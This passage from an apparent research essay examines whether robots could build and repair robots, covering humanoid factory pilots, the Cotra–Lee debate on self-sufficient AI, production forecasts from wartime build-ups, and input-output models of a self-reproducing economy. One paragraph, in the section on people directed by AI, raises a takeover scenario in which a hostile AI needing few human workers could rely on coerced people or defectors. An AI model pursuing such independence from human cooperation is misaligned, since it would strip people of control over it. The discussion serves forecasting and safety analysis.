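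Companies don't always mean the same thing by "shift". Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (2025) reports that a team of robots from the Chinese firm AgiBot completed two full logistics shifts, of more than 800 boxes each, during a three-hour livestream, so those shifts can't have lasted eight hours.

Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, called mean time between failures a key measure of progress and said it was improving, according to TechNode (2026), but he gave no figure. eWEEK's *Xiaomi Puts Humanoid Robots on a Factory Clock* lists other details Xiaomi left out in March, including how often operators had to step in and what the robot did when a part was misaligned.

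### Why running hours and repairs matter more than a demonstration

A robot that breaks down once every 100 hours on average has a 99% chance of getting through a one-hour demonstration and a 92% chance of getting through an eight-hour shift. Over a year of 6,000 working hours, it would break down about 60 times.

Low utilisation also delays the return on a robot. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks, or about 1,000 hours, if it worked around the clock in place of someone who costs $30 an hour. The BMW pilot took nearly nine months to accumulate that many hours.

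For the production loop, the more important comparison is between the work a robot does in its lifetime and the work it takes to build one. By a rough estimate, the hypothetical humanoid would take 1,270 hours of labour to build, including the whole supply chain. A robot that did less than that before wearing out could not replace itself, even if it could do every job involved. The 1,250 hours at BMW fall just short. If the cycles were slow because of the robot's pace, the work it did in that time would have taken only about 700 hours at the speed the job required.

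Figure retired the Figure 02 because the company had a new model, so the pilot does not show how long the robot could have lasted. A robot that worked 6,000 hours a year for three years at human speed would do 18,000 hours of work, enough to build 14 successors if it never needed repairs. If every 100 hours of work led to ten hours of repair by another robot, repairs would use up a tenth of those 18,000 hours.

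Figure's most common hardware failure at BMW was in the forearm, where motors, wiring and electronics share a small, hot space. For the next model, its engineers removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist. It is encouraging that one pilot was enough to find the weakness and prompt a redesign, but each redesigned robot starts without an operating record of its own.

### Where the remaining hours are

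Final assembly accounts for about 8% of the hypothetical humanoid's 1,270 hours of labour if it takes 100 hours, and 1% if it takes 12, as on the leaner line in Foshan. Making the reducers takes another 50 to 60 hours, and assembling the circuit boards perhaps 7. So more than 85% of the hours go into the other parts, the materials, the freight and the machines that suppliers use. The total is based on the cost of parts, so it counts profits and office work as factory labour. Even so, robots could take over all final assembly and still leave most of the work to people.

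An expanding industry needs a different mix of workers from one that only maintains its output, because it also has to build factories and power plants. Binder expects the physical work in a fast-growing automated economy to be mainly construction, machining and assembly. Mining is only about 1% of output in his figures.

One job often combines several of the kinds of work below, so the sorting is rough.

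| Work | What machines already do | What tends to need people |
|---|---|---|
| Handling | Load fixtures, sort parts, carry boxes | Jams, damaged or missing parts |
| Assembly | Put together motors and amplifiers | Cables, hands, small production runs |
| Machine setting | Change jaws, run stored programs | Choosing tools, approving the first part |
| Maintenance | Clean dies, top up cutting fluid | Opening machines, replacing worn parts |
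| Fault finding | Flag defects and odd readings | Reaching the fault, testing a guess |
| Construction | Dig and lift, usually with an operator | Fitting pipes, cables and equipment |
| Mining | Drill and haul, some of it remotely | Breakdowns, changing ground |
| Transport | Move goods inside factories, drive some taxis | Loading, unloading, roadside repair |

Nearly all the humanoid trials involve handling or one repeated operation. These tasks are a sensible place to start because the robot can practise the same movement thousands of times. Maintenance and fault finding offer far less practice, since a technician may see a particular breakdown only once a year.

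Household trials offer some evidence on unfamiliar work. In September 2026, Figure tested its robots in 30 homes they had never been in, on jobs such as folding towels and making beds. The robots completed 56% of the trials (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). Software trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9%. Better training helped a lot, but a factory would not keep a technician who failed at almost half of all repairs.

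### Ten years or fifty

In their debate, Cotra expects self-sufficient AI within about ten years and Lee within about fifty. Such AI would have to run power plants and chip plants as well as robot production, so self-sufficiency is a stricter condition than closing the production loop for robots.

They also apply different tests. Lee often asks whether a robot would be worth buying, and says that one needing a new elbow motor every week would not be. Cotra's definition requires that the system can keep going, however wastefully. A fleet of unreliable robots could fail Lee's test and pass Cotra's if it built and repaired robots faster than they broke down. But her definition also requires the robots to be in place already, and companies won't install millions of them unless they are profitable. In Planned Obsolescence, she argues that AI companies and chip makers would race to automate as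 soon as the machines were capable, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

### Bad bodies or bad brains

Figure's household trials support Cotra's view that software is the main limit on today's humanoids, because better training data greatly raised the success rate. The forearm failures at BMW support Lee's view that the bodies are also inadequate.

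Binder offers a way to tell whether a robot is limited by its body or by its control. If a machine can do a job when a skilled person controls it, its body is good enough for that job. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Binder also points out that amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

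These examples show that crude hands can do a lot of skilled work. They are weaker evidence about speed and cost, because Binder says remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present. People who use a hook also often have a natural hand, and they feel some of the grip through the cable that works the hook. A better test would have technicians repair robots and machine tools through a remotely controlled humanoid, and compare their times with those of technicians using their own hands.

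The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that current robots can learn human dexterity. According to Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, he argues that human touch is so complex that engineers lack the sensors to record the signals a hand relies on. Robots therefore have no data for learning this part of the skill. Others reply that a robot doesn't need to sense the world as a person does. Self-driving cars use radar and lidar to make up for cameras that are in some ways worse than human eyes. A robot hand could similarly combine pressure and infrared sensors.

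The plug experiments partly support this reply, since touch sensors made up for a missing wrist camera. But a robot can do without one kind of sensor only if the other still works. A technician reaching behind a panel to find a loose connector can't see it and has to rely on touch. Brooks's objection therefore seems stronger for maintenance than for handling parts on an open bench.

Lee accepts that robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if they were cheap and reliable, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. Binder goes further and expects engineers to mount tools directly on robot arms. Both suggestions are plausible for new factories, but much less so for the millions of machines already in use.

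### Durability and the long wait for reliability

Lee puts more weight on repair. A human body can work for decades and heals its own small injuries, while a robot prototype may run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. His example is Starship, whose delivery robots are little more than boxes on wheels. Six years ago they seemed ready to spread everywhere, but they still haven't, although the company has grown a great deal.

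Lee admits he doesn't know exactly why, but suggests a mixture of reliability, maintenance labour and thin profit margins. Only some of these apply to robots that make robots. A robot that breaks down in a factory is close to the repair shop and spare parts, while someone has to go and fetch one that breaks down on a pavement.

Lee's other comparison is with self-driving cars. Ten years ago, Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly, and observers found it very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%. Xiaomi's reported success rate rose from 90.2% in March 2026 to 98% in July, so the failure rate fell to about a fifth of its earlier level in four months. If that pace continued, the failure rate would reach one in 10,000 around August 2027. Lee's experience with Waymo is a good reason not to rely on that date, and the March and July figures also cover different sets of tasks.

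Cotra expects general-purpose robots to become able to do the hard physical tasks at about the same time, as happened with language models and writing tasks. Programmers had automated arithmetic and chess one at a time, with special software. Training on a very broad range of text then produced models that could code, converse and write essays, all at about the same time.

Physical training data are much scarcer than text, however. Maxam reports that Xiaomi trained its latest model on 100,000 hours of robot data. Xinhua reports that a 40-robot training centre, which opened in Cixi, China, in May 2026, expects to produce just over 90 hours of effective training a day. At that rate, it would need about three years to reach 100,000 hours. Robots already at work could supply data much faster, so the first large deployments may speed up the ones that follow.

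### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the plants. His reason is that thousands of people in the industry know which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong without those settings.

Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI systems on much of this knowledge by then, because automating the work is profitable. She also argues that more capable systems could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. She adds that demand from AI companies is already straining the chip maker TSMC, and Collier points out that a shortage of trained people comes up whenever Americans discuss making more chips at home. Lee agrees that more plants would be profitable, but he suspects that most of the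 routine work in them is already automated and that the remaining work is repair by people with very specific knowledge.

Nexperia's Chinese unit needed about nine months to reach trial production with new transistor wafers, even with experienced staff. Faster thinking would shorten only part of such a delay, because engineers have to wait for each wafer to go through the plant before they can test the result. An AI system could try many settings in parallel, but only if it had spare wafers and machines.

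Tacit knowledge is a bigger obstacle for a robot industry that suddenly loses all humans than for one that takes over from them in a planned, gradual handover. Over several years, the second industry could record what technicians do and ask them why, though the technicians would have to cooperate in training their replacements.

### Small jobs in many places

The Spartanburg body shop shows how much human work can remain when firms automate nearly all of a job, as Lee expects them to. BMW Group says that more than 2,000 robots work there and that 99% of the welding is automatic. The shop also has 1,000 workers and produces 1,450 car bodies a day, which is about 5.5 hours of labour per body if each person works eight hours. The 99% covers only welding, and people still monitor the welds and check dimensions and surfaces.

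A remote site has the same problem on a smaller scale. If a mine has 200 automated jobs and each needs human attention 1% of the time, the leftover work would fill two full-time posts. Two general-purpose robots could do it only if they could handle all 200 kinds of task. Specialised machines would not help, because each would be idle 99% of the time.

Humanoids, or something equally versatile, matter most here. Lee calls them a canary in the coal mine for this reason. In ordinary car production, cheaper machines may be the better choice. According to Carscoops, Ben Armstrong of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology says humanoids there could be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". General Motors is trying collaborative robots with arms and hands but no legs.

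Binder is less worried about the last few tasks, because workers freed from other tasks could do them while output grew. That may be true of a robot industry that includes people, but such an industry does not meet Cotra's condition, under which a single essential task that only humans can do would eventually stop the whole system.

### People directed by AI

AI systems may run production for a long period while people still do much of the physical work. Cotra describes workers with cameras on their heads and earpieces through which an AI tells them what to do. They would not need specialist knowledge, because the AI would supply it. Lee thinks this will be possible at least a decade before robots can do everything people do at a competitive cost. Cotra asks whether a few thousand such workers, alongside millions of robots, could sustain a large AI population. Lee thinks it would take tens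 of millions, because the remaining jobs are so widely scattered.

Forethought treats AI-directed labour as the first stage of rapid industrial growth because it requires better software but not better robots. It estimates that output could rise about tenfold. AI guidance would make workers about twice as productive, better management would make firms three times as productive, and former office workers would double the manual workforce. These factors multiply to 12, which Forethought rounds to 10.

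The estimate is probably too high for a robot supply chain, at least at first. The factor of three comes from the gap between top and average firms, and some of that gap is due to better machines and locations, which advice cannot supply. Producing ten times as much also takes far more ore, electricity and furnace time. Guidance would help most where knowledge is scarce, as in machine setting and fault finding. An untrained worker might repair a gear grinder by following instructions through an earpiece, and a recording of the repair could then help train a robot.

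Cotra also has a safety reason for tracking how many people the system still needs. If it needs tens of millions, a hostile AI would depend on the cooperation of much of society. If it needs only hundreds or a few thousand, coerced people or willing defectors might be enough.

### What would change their minds

Both would watch how fast humanoids improve and how many of them companies make. Cotra would also like to see a graph of progress in robot hands, and to know whether anyone could build an excellent hand for $100 million. If someone could, the remaining problem is cost, which tends to fall with experience; otherwise, engineers are missing something more basic. Several years without progress in general-purpose robotics would push her forecast later.

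Lee would move towards her view if humanoids quickly became cheaper and easier to repair, or if their numbers grew rapidly even though they were not very good. Production has started to rise in that way, with PrimeBOT passing its 10,000th humanoid in 2026. But UBTECH can make far more robots than it has been selling, and rising production is weak evidence against Lee's view if nobody uses the robots.

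Cotra and Lee would interpret some results differently. If specialised machines took over more of the work in chip plants and power stations, Cotra would count it as progress towards self-sufficiency. Lee would expect that shift anyway, and if few humanoids appeared alongside those machines, he would take it as a sign that people will keep an essential role.

No industry has ever run without people, so neither forecast can draw on a record of similar events. Lee reasons from self-driving cars and Cotra from language models, and a robot technician might resemble either. Repair records from working robot fleets would test the two forecasts more directly than another successful shift, because they would show how many hours of repair robots need per thousand hours of work and how much of that repair other robots can do.

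## Robot production forecasts from past industrial build-ups

In their April 2026 study, Denain and Rivière used rapid industrial build-ups of the past to estimate how fast robot production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assumed that demand would then be almost unlimited, that money would be no obstacle, and that ordinary engineers and factory workers would do the building.

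### Output in 2025

The doubling times below describe growth from 2022 to 2025.

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months |

If the humanoid trend continued, the world would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière consider this extrapolation very speculative. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity, which requires only a few robots per buyer. The trend is still some evidence about future production, because humanoid output has grown faster than that of many products at a similar stage,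 and it did so before manufacturers had much reason to invest in automated production lines.

Quadruped robots are a better guide, since customers buy them for inspection and security work. Chinese makers sell them for over 90% less than Boston Dynamics does, and the cheapest costs about $1,600.

Industrial robot arms have the longest record. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports more than 600,000 new industrial robots in 2025, up 11% from 2024. China installed 354,000 of them, an increase of almost 60,000, which was nearly all of the world's growth. The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. At that pace, annual installations would double in about nine years, close to Denain and Rivière's figure of eight.

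### Humanoids in 2026

Research firms disagree about how many humanoids companies shipped in the first half of 2026. GDN Online (2026) reports a count by Smart Analytics Global, and *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports one by IDC. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives a third. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) gives a Chinese industry committee's figure for China alone.

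| Count, first half of 2026 | All makers | AgiBot | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 | 9,700 | Over 7,000 |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | Over 8,600 | About 5,000 |
| Chinese industry committee | Over 40,000 | – | – |

Even the 2025 base is uncertain, since the research firm Omdia counted only a little over 13,000 humanoids that year, according to Fortune (2026).

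The three research firms agree more closely on growth. Their figures imply that shipments doubled every five to six months in the year to mid-2026, so the trend had held until then, but it may have slowed since. Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Compared with the average quarter in the first half, the third-quarter count implies a doubling about every eight months, though one quarter is limited evidence.

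Few of these robots work in industry. Counterpoint Research estimates that 13% of shipments in the first half went to manufacturing and 5% to logistics, about 4,000 robots in total. More than 60% went to entertainment, research and data collection. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from parks, shops and other public places, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). In *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, Counterpoint Research expected logistics, manufacturing and the car industry to take 72% of new humanoids in 2027, which would require the mix of customers to change very quickly.

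### Small robots in the totals

The total also depends on what counts as a humanoid. UBTECH sold 16,123 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Gasgoo, but only 921 of them were full-size. The company defines "full-size" robots as those over 160 centimetres tall that are neither toys nor remote-controlled, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026). Most of the other 15,200 were presumably small robots for homes and schools.

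UBTECH's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports revenue of 590.3 million yuan from full-size robots and related services, or about $96,000 per robot. Small humanoids brought in 32.7 million yuan, or about $320 each.

Counterpoint counts only about a thousand UBTECH humanoids, so it evidently leaves out nearly all the small desktop robots. Including them would raise its total to about 37,000, so they could explain most of the gap with the Chinese committee's count.

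Counting small and full-size robots together can hide a trend or create a false one. If UBTECH's small-robot sales halved while its full-size sales rose tenfold, its total would rise by only 4%. Strong sales of a toy robot could also be mistaken for a boom in robot labour.

Full-size sales alone are also an unreliable guide. UBTECH sold roughly 45 full-size robots in the first half of 2025 and about 20 times as many in the first half of 2026. But it sold 1,079 in the whole of 2025, about 1,030 of them in the second half. Sales therefore fell by about 11% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, perhaps because customers take most deliveries late in the year. Lack of capacity did not cause the fall, since UBTECH could already make more than 6,000 full-size robots a year at the end of 2025.

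### What wars did to production

To estimate how much a jump in demand could speed up production, Denain and Rivière compared yearly growth before and after six wartime shocks. A multiplier of 2 means output doubled in a year. The last column shows the later multiplier divided by the earlier one.

| Case | Before | After | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
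| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and European shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière use a range of 1.4 to 2.2 for the multiplier, based on the most comparable cases. This excludes rubber, which had the highest multiplier, and drones, which had the lowest. The rubber industry started from almost nothing and took four years to build, even with huge government funding. The drone multiplier probably covers all kinds of drones, because production of the small attack drones used in Ukraine grew much faster, from the output of craft workshops to more than 2 million a year.

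The factor of 1.4 to 2.2 has very different effects on different robots. Quadruped output now grows about 2.3-fold a year. Multiplying that by the factor gives growth of 3.2- to 5.1-fold, which shortens the doubling time from 10 months to between 5 and 7. For arms, the same calculation shortens it from 98 months to between 10 and 20. That is a bold assumption for such a settled industry, though makers of artillery shells did go from no growth to 70% a year.

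These cases could understate how fast robot production would grow, because machines that replaced much of the world's manual labour would be worth far more than tanks. They could also overstate it, because wartime governments can order car makers to build weapons, and few would do the same for robots in peacetime. All six cases are build-ups that went ahead, and including shortages that persisted despite strong demand, such as the car industry's chip shortage of 2021, would lower the range.

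### Factories, floor space and staff

Output can't grow much faster than its present trend until new factories open. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière consider six to nine months the best case for a robot factory in China and 10 to 12 months more usual. They allow two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing plant is faster there. Ford refitted its factory in Louisville, Kentucky, for electric cars in eight to ten months.

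One estimate of how many factories the world would need is based on Agility Robotics' RoboFab, which has about 6,500 square metres of floor and a target of 10,000 humanoids a year, though it currently makes 150 to 500. The estimate is based on the assumption that RoboFab would reach 60% of its target, or about one robot per square metre a year, which is close to a car plant's rate. Making ten million humanoids a year would then take about 10 million square metres, or some 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

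UBTECH's Liuzhou factory, which opened after the study, is planned to make 10,000 robots a year in 14,000 square metres, or 0.7 per square metre. At that rate, the number of very large plants needed would rise to about 28. But if the line ran at the same pace day and night instead of for a single shift, six such plants would be enough, so floor space does not seem to limit production much.

The staffing estimate is weaker. Denain and Rivière use battery and car factories to estimate that the 20 plants would take 40,000 people to build and 40,000 to 120,000 to run. If the plants had as many workers per square metre as RoboFab would have with its planned staff of 500, they would need nearly 800,000. Large plants should use labour more efficiently, but perhaps not six times as efficiently. Both figures also leave out workers at suppliers, who do most of the work.

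### The forecast for the end of 2030

In the study's main scenario, demand jumps at the end of 2027. Denain and Rivière assume that by then humanoid output will have reached about 200,000 a year and its growth will have slowed to a doubling every nine months. The latest figures are consistent with this. At that pace, Counterpoint's 16,000 a quarter would grow to a yearly rate of roughly 230,000 by the end of 2027.

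A doubling every nine months is a yearly multiplier of about 2.5. Applying the wartime factors for three years gives

200,000 × (2.5 × 1.4)³ = 8.6 million

200,000 × (2.5 × 2.2)³ = 33 million,

which they round to 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

Their final forecast is lower. They consider 1.5 to 3 million robots a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. They think more than 15 million would require unusual luck and probably robots with simple hands.

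Part of the difference arises because building factories would take up much of 2028. If output grew only at its old rate that year and at the faster rates for the next two, it would reach 6 to 15 million. The supply of reducers accounts for much of the rest. Denain and Rivière think reducer makers could support the cautious forecast's 1.5 to 3 million by 2030 with their current expansion plans, so that forecast depends more on reducer supply than on wartime history.

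Market forecasts that don't assume a sudden jump in demand are lower still. In April 2026, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicted more than 510,000 humanoids a year by 2030. By September, the firm had raised this to more than 750,000, according to Koetsier. A forecast that rises by almost half in five months deserves little confidence, but even the higher figure is only half of what Denain and Rivière call clearly achievable. The scenario's timing is therefore as important as its growth rates, because the build-up starts later if robots are not good enough to create that jump in demand by 2027.

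### Could car factories make a billion robots?

Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, reaches a far higher figure by starting from the car industry. The world makes about 90 million cars a year. At 1,500 kilograms each, that is 135 billion kilograms of finished machinery. Todd assumes that a humanoid weighs 80 kilograms and that converted factories would turn out half as much weight in robots as they did in cars:

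135 billion × 0.5 / 80 = 844 million,

or roughly a billion robots a year, perhaps within five years.

He expects demand on this scale because he thinks robots will become very cheap. If costs fall by 20% with every doubling of output, a thousandfold increase would cut the cost of a $100,000 robot to about $10,000, or 40 cents an hour over three years of continuous work, before maintenance and power. Recent prices have fallen more slowly. In IDC's figures, shipments rose 5.3-fold in a year while the average price fell from around $37,000 to just under $30,000, or about 8% per doubling of shipments. Part of that fall may reflect a change in which models people bought.

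The weakest part of the estimate is that it compares robots and cars by weight. In an online discussion of the estimate, also titled *How quickly could robots scale up?*, commenters object that a robot has more motors and joints than a car and needs more machine time per kilogram. Todd accepts that this might halve the result, but he thinks lighter parts are easier to make. Neither adjustment accounts for parts that car factories don't make, such as reducers. At 22 reducers each, 844 million humanoids would need about 1,100 times as many as the world now makes.

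A reader whom Todd quotes makes a similar point about suppliers. Car plants stop when suppliers at any of several layers fail to deliver. The reader thinks robots have more in common with surgical robots and chip-making equipment, which people still largely build by hand, than with cars, and expects the scale-up to take 20 years. The argument about suppliers is strong, as shortages of chips and wire harnesses showed. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) puts AgiBot's output so far at 20,000 humanoids, which makes the comparison with hand-built machines harder to defend.

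Other objections matter less. People will still want cars, but Todd replies that converting only half the car factories would still yield half a billion robots. He also passes on a suggestion that a billion humanoids a year would need ten times today's lithium output, which is probably much too high because their batteries, at 2 to 4 kilowatt-hours each, would equal one to two times the world's current battery output.

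Wartime growth rates also suggest that a billion robots in five years is unlikely. Starting from 10,000 robots a year, output would have to rise tenfold every year. Rubber, the fastest case in Denain and Rivière's table, grew 4.65-fold a year. Five years at that rate would turn 10,000 into about 22 million. Todd concedes in the discussion that wartime industry didn't quite manage tenfold annual growth for five years. If car factories can't make robots, he expects the build-up to take much longer, since output that doubles annually takes 17 years to go from 10,000 to a billion. The debate between Cotra and Lee includes a similar estimate of 10 to 20 years to go from a fully capable prototype to 100 million or a billion robots.

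### When robots join the workforce

Neither Denain and Rivière's forecast nor Todd's forecast of a billion robots in five years includes the effect of robots helping to make more robots. One commenter calls this effect the dominant factor in growth. Todd replies that robots would add little at first because there are already plenty of human workers, but that companies might later struggle to hire enough people.

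The hypothetical humanoid gives a rough idea of when that might happen. At 1,270 hours of labour per robot, building 10 million a year would take 12.7 billion hours, or more than 6 million people working 2,000 hours each. About 2 million fully capable robots working 6,000 hours a year could do the same work. If production were on course for 10 million a year by the end of 2030, the world would probably have 2 million robots earlier that year. Past build-ups would then be a poor guide to what came next, because the tanks and fighter planes they produced did not help to build more.

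## Economic models of a self-reproducing robot industry

Economists can account for the work robots would do in making more robots by calculating how fast a stock of machines, buildings and robots would grow if all its output went into making more of the same. John von Neumann developed the general method before he turned to self-copying machines. The data for the calculation come from input-output tables.

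An input-output table lists what each industry buys from every other industry. For aluminium smelting, for example, it shows how many cents' worth of electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar's worth of metal. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry owns. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and according to Binder he was right to within a couple of percentage points. However, full automation would change today's economy far more than the American economy changed between 1945 and 1950.

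### The growth rate of a one-product economy

In a model economy with a single product, that product serves as both raw material and machinery. Making a dollar's worth of it uses up A dollars of inputs, and each dollar of yearly output requires B dollars of capital, meaning machines and buildings. A share d of the capital wears out every year.

If yearly output is X, the economy uses up AX and owns capital worth BX, of which it has to replace dBX. If people consume nothing, the remaining X − AX − dBX becomes new capital. Dividing this by the existing capital, BX, gives the growth rate:

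g = (1 − A)/B − d.

With A = 0.5, B = 0.7 and d = 0.1,

g = 0.5/0.7 − 0.1 = 0.61 a year,

and the doubling time is ln 2 / 0.61, or 1.1 years.

Labour does not appear in the formula because robots are part of the capital. In today's economy, extra factories would have no one to staff them, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital.

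Under this formula, growth also depends heavily on working hours. If the same machines ran twice as long and produced twice as much, B would fall to 0.35 and growth would rise to 1.33 a year, a doubling every six months.

### From one industry to hundreds

With several industries, growth also depends on their relative sizes. Suppose there are two industries, machines and materials, where nothing wears out and every plant needs machines worth one year of its output. If a dollar's worth of machines takes 50 cents' worth of materials, the materials industry must be half the size of the machine industry. For every dollar of machines made each year, the two industries together use $1.50 of machines, so the stock grows at a rate of 1/1.5, or about 0.67, per year. If materials plants needed twice as much machinery, the rate would fall to 0.5, even with no change in the machine factories.

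For hundreds of industries, x becomes a list of outputs, and A, B and D become tables of the inputs, capital and yearly replacements that each industry needs from every other:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

The von Neumann growth rate is the highest g for which this balance can hold. A computer finds this rate and the proportions that achieve it.

### Binder's estimate

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) applies the method to 398 American industries. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, assumes that robots and AI can do every job but that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017, the year of the latest detailed tables. If labour were free and plants kept their present operating hours, the economy would grow at a rate of 0.61 a year, as in the one-product example.

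He then adds two industries to supply the labour. A robot body costs $30,000 and works almost all the time, so it replaces about four people. No mature robot industry exists to supply data, so he estimates its purchases from a mix of existing industries: 40% machinery, 30% electronics, 20% motor vehicles and 10% electrical equipment. For computing, he uses an estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second could match a human brain, although the plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. On that basis, one server could replace more than a hundred workers. It costs $425,000, including its share of a data centre.

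The table shows what happens as he adds each cost. "Emergency" means plants run around the clock, as in wartime, but still stop for maintenance. "All week" means they never stop.

| Costs included | Emergency: growth per year | Doubling time | All week: growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.85 | 10 months | 1.38 | 6 months |
| Robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months | 1.26 | 7 months |
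| Dearer mining and fuel | 0.70 | 12 months | 1.20 | 7 months |
| Construction lags | 0.59 | 1.2 years | 0.95 | 9 months |
| Consumption | 0.32 | 2.2 years | 0.57 | 1.2 years |

Robots make up only 1.4% of output in this economy, and data centres 0.5%. Machinery rises from 1.1% of output today to 17.1%, and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%. Most of the effort in a self-reproducing industry would therefore go into factories and the machines inside them.

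The low share for robots depends on their cost and reliability. If robot bodies cost ten times as much and AI labour needed ten times as much computing, growth at emergency hours would fall from 0.79 to 0.46 a year. That fall of about two-fifths seems significant, although Binder wrote in his August summary that a tenfold rise in these costs would make no significant difference. Robots that spent most of their time waiting for repairs would raise the cost of robot labour much as a higher price would.

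The result does not depend much on the choice of country. With free labour and present working hours, doubling times calculated from 16 other sets of national accounts range from 1.0 years in France to 1.8 in Germany. These accounts are less detailed and include a second set for the United States. They do not include China, which makes many of the world's robot parts.

### Ore, fuel, delay and consumption

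A growing economy has to mine poorer ores. Copper ore now contains about 0.5% copper on average. Binder estimates that an economy ten times as large would be mining ore with about 0.15% copper, which would require 3.3 times as much mining capital per ton of metal. Such an economy might also have to mine and process 50 to 100 kilograms of rare earths for each kilogram of dysprosium in its magnets.

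Higher capital requirements for mining metals would hardly slow growth because mining is such a small part of the economy. Even if mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed ten times as much capital, growth at emergency hours would only fall from 0.79 to 0.77. A tenfold rise in the capital needed for oil and gas would matter much more, cutting growth to 0.41. Oil would run out in any case, because building an economy five times the present size would take at least 2,500 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion remain.

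Replacing all fossil fuels gives a growth rate of 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. The solar figure looks optimistic, because four hours of storage would not keep a factory running through the night. Both rates are well below the 0.70 in the table, and neither includes construction lags. The headline doubling time of 1.2 years is therefore based on cheaper energy than Binder's all-electric cases are. In August he put the doubling time without fossil fuels closer to two years than one.

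Delay costs more in a fast-growing economy because materials tied up in an unfinished factory could have been producing more capital. If new capital starts work T years after the economy produces it, the one-product formula becomes

g × e^(gT) = (1 − A)/B − d.

With the earlier values, a six-month delay lowers growth from 0.61 to 0.48 a year, and a two-year delay lowers it to 0.32. The average delay is about half the construction time, because builders install the last machines just before a factory opens. Binder's table uses average delays of six months for structures and one month for equipment, which corresponds to a construction time of about a year.

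That is realistic for a factory but not for a mine. New mines have recently taken almost 18 years to open, and the model has no separate delay for them. A determined government could shorten the exploration and permitting that take up much of that time, but several doublings could still pass before a new mine produced anything.

For consumption, Binder uses a standard formula for how much a society would choose to save:

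actual growth = (g − ρ)/η,

where ρ measures how much people discount the future and η how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. His results fit ρ = 0.1 and η = 1.5. For plants that never stop, (0.95 − 0.1)/1.5 gives 0.57 a year. Such formulas describe a single planner, but real countries and firms compete. If two equal economies could each grow by 0.8 a year and only one of them reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would be more than twice as large after two years.

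### Getting there from today's economy

All these rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few machine builders. Binder models the transition with a simpler table of 71 industries and finds that it takes several years. Electricity generation, which is already large and needs a lot of capital, would double in about four years and again in another two. Annual robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years, compared with the 5 to 10 million that Denain and Rivière consider plausible by the end of 2030 with human labour.

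Physical goods would probably become more expensive at first, as investors bid for machinery and builders. More people might work in factories during the boom. The model assumes that investors react immediately, and it begins when full automation is already possible, without specifying when that will be.

### Forethought's estimate and its three stages

Forethought reached a similar first doubling time in 2025 by two rougher methods. One compares the capital in American manufacturing, $5.4 trillion in 2022, with the sector's value added, $2.6 trillion. (The research note prints billions, evidently by mistake.) Value added is output minus purchased inputs, so this ratio is the (1 − A)/B of the one-product formula:

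2.6/5.4 = 0.48 a year.

If a tenth of the capital wears out each year, the growth rate is 0.38 per year and the doubling time is 1.8 years, close to Forethought's unadjusted figure of two years. Forethought then uses its judgement to shorten its estimate by a factor of two to four, to about a year or less, mainly because AI could manage factories better.

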